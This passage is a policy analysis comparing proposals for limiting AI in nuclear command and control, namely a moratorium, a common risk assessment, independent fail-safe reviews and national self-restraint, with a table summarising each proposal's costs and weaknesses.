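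A machine that makes launch decisions should be worth little or nothing to most governments. Lin calls the idea absurd, and by his account a state that promised not to build one would give up nothing useful. The main exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret, so it evidently saw some value in the system even without the deterrent effect of announcing it. An unverified promise would be least reliable from a state with that fear.

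### Agreements that do not depend on inspections

Perry World House suggests that cooperation may be easier on AI in nuclear weapons than on other nuclear or AI issues. Traditional arms control has poor prospects at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and an NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document.

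Perry World House rejects the common criticism that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It argues that the speed that matters is the speed at which militaries can absorb AI, and that this is slow enough for an agreement to remain relevant for years. The argument is persuasive for missile-warning networks, which contain a lot of old equipment, but less so for chatbots that analysts can start using the day they receive an account.

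Companies' involvement could also help, because some of the standards and tests for commercial AI are already public. Two governments could agree to follow the same published test without revealing their military software. Neither would be sure that the other had run the test honestly, but each would know more clearly what the other had promised.

*Beyond the Rome Declaration*, from the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, lists older measures that governments could adapt, including crisis hotlines, contacts between militaries, and advance notice of missile launches and major exercises. A rival can check a launch notice against its own satellite data, so the notice is useful even without computer inspections. A hotline would partly address the problem in Lin's automated chain, because it would give a leader a source of information outside the system. The person at the other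 end might lie, but the leader could at least weigh a denial against the warning.

The Rome Declaration, an appeal on AI risks, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The European Leadership Network thinks this deserves serious consideration, but expects negotiations to take time and wants the smaller measures to proceed in the meantime. A treaty would also need to define "reckless", and governments have not yet defined "human control". Kimball of the Arms Control Association favours a formal commitment to human control and technical talks on "firebreaks", or barriers against escalation. The talks may be the more valuable part, since they could settle what the commitment requires.

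In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin welcomes unofficial talks among experts from nuclear-armed states and calls the movement towards a common commitment on military AI an important step. He objects, though, to relying on agreements to remove the threat from a rival's AI. He also points out that a 2023 American declaration on military AI used words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" but left each state to decide what they meant.

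### A moratorium on advanced models

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report for the European Leadership Network, makes the strictest of the three main proposals, a moratorium on advanced AI models in NC3. The moratorium would go further than a promise about launch decisions, because it would keep these models out of warning and decision support even if a person made the final choice.

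The case for a moratorium is that current deep-learning models make errors, are opaque and have security flaws, which is why Saltini considers them unfit for nuclear decisions. Shanahan favours applying the precautionary principle to nuclear operations, so that those who want to introduce a risky technology must first show that it is safe. This makes sense when a single failure could be irreversible, but is less convincing when the existing system is also dangerous, because delay is then risky too.

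A moratorium would exclude useful tools along with dangerous ones. A machine-learning program that detects faulty sensors, for example, could reduce false alarms without assessing whether an attack was under way. The moratorium might also cover programs that detect intruders in communication networks. Engineers could do some of this work with rule-based software, but perhaps not as well.

A moratorium on advanced models would also have gaps. It would allow a chain of rule-based programs, which could leave a leader just as badly informed as a chain of learned models. It would also allow a language model in an ordinary intelligence office, even if its reports eventually reached nuclear commanders. A government could declare a moratorium alone, but it might abandon it if it believed a rival was gaining an advantage. A joint moratorium would be hard to verify.

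It would help to decide at the start what evidence would end the moratorium. Otherwise officials might lift it under pressure from a contractor or a crisis, or keep it long after models had become safer than the equipment they would replace.

### A common risk assessment

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that American agencies write a common method for assessing AI in NC3 and in the care of warheads, without prohibiting any use in advance. Engineers would measure how often a model fabricates information, using data similar to what it would process in use. They would also test whether operators trust the model too much and whether attackers can manipulate it.

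Under the memo's proposal, five organisations would draft the method, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy office and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads. The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would then apply it. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials decide on requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. The council lacks dedicated AI expertise.

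An assessment can distinguish between uses that a moratorium might treat alike. The NNSA is increasingly using AI to simulate ageing warheads, sometimes with a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of an existing weapon. According to the memo, this is less risky than using AI in early warning, although an insecure model could leak secret design data.

The proposal's main weakness is that it sets no pass mark. Suppose testers find that a tired crew accepts 5 per cent of a program's false warnings, compared with 8 per cent for the old system. The officials would still have to decide whether 5 per cent was acceptable. If they chose after seeing the results, they might be tempted to set a limit that the program already met. Saltini and Pan's proposed ceiling on the yearly risk of accidental launch could supply a standard, if anyone could estimate that risk well enough.

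The tests would cost money and delay some projects. But the United States expects to spend at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years on modernising its nuclear forces, so even an expensive testing programme would be a small part of the total.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of its nuclear weapons and related systems. Reviewers look for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that a state can conduct these reviews without negotiating with anyone.

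The United States has already carried out a fail-safe review. Congress required the defence secretary to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and related systems. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and that officials briefed Congress on the results. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes workshops that the European Leadership Network and its Asia-Pacific counterpart have since held with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) joined a call for all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, naming AI in attack warning and decision-making as a growing risk.

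Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that fail-safe reviews now need to cover AI specifically. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that tests could validate them and that human judgement was central, but she thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. She also wants more attention to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, because these can shape what a leader believes in a crisis.

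This breadth is the proposal's greatest strength. A reviewer could trace each claim in a briefing on nuclear options back to its source, even if the source lay outside nuclear command. That might reveal an unmarked AI finding like the one that led American forces to prepare to board the Chinese ship. A moratorium confined to NC3 would miss such a finding, and the Federation's risk assessment might too.

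But a review does not prohibit anything, and a government can ignore its advice. Much of the evidence would have to remain secret, so rivals would have little reason to feel reassured. Periodic reviews can also become outdated quickly. If reviewers returned every five years and a supplier updated its model every month, the model would change about 60 times between visits. The military would need to repeat at least some tests after each important update.

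### How self-restraint compares

Lin's alternative is for each government to restrain itself, using his six tests to judge which uses are less risky.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who decides | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (Saltini) | Advanced models in NC3 | Governments, together or alone | Loses useful tools and misses AI outside NC3 |
| Risk assessment (Federation of American Scientists) | Nothing in advance | Pentagon officials, STRATCOM and the NNSA | Needs extensive testing and has no pass mark |
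| Fail-safe reviews (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | Nothing directly | Independent reviewers advise the government | Needs access to secrets, and the government can ignore the advice |
| Self-restraint (Lin) | Whatever a government judges too risky | Each government's policymakers | Gives rivals no assurance and depends on honest scoring |

Self-restraint is the easiest option, and a government can begin at once. The government can also allow a program that detects faults while rejecting one that recommends nuclear strikes, which would not be possible under a broad moratorium. But the officials who want a system may also be the ones who evaluate it, and a government under threat could change its mind without telling anyone. The Federation's assessment would give those officials test results to use in their evaluations, and an independent review would make overly favorable evaluations harder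 to hide.

A government could combine these approaches without waiting for a treaty. It would make sense to begin with a review, because officials cannot assess or suspend AI systems they do not know they have. They could then test the uses they wanted to keep. In the meantime, a moratorium limited to systems that recommend or order nuclear strikes would require little sacrifice, since no government has publicly said that it needs such systems. If the government also published its definition of human control and the tests it required, rivals would know what it had promised, though they still could not verify its software.
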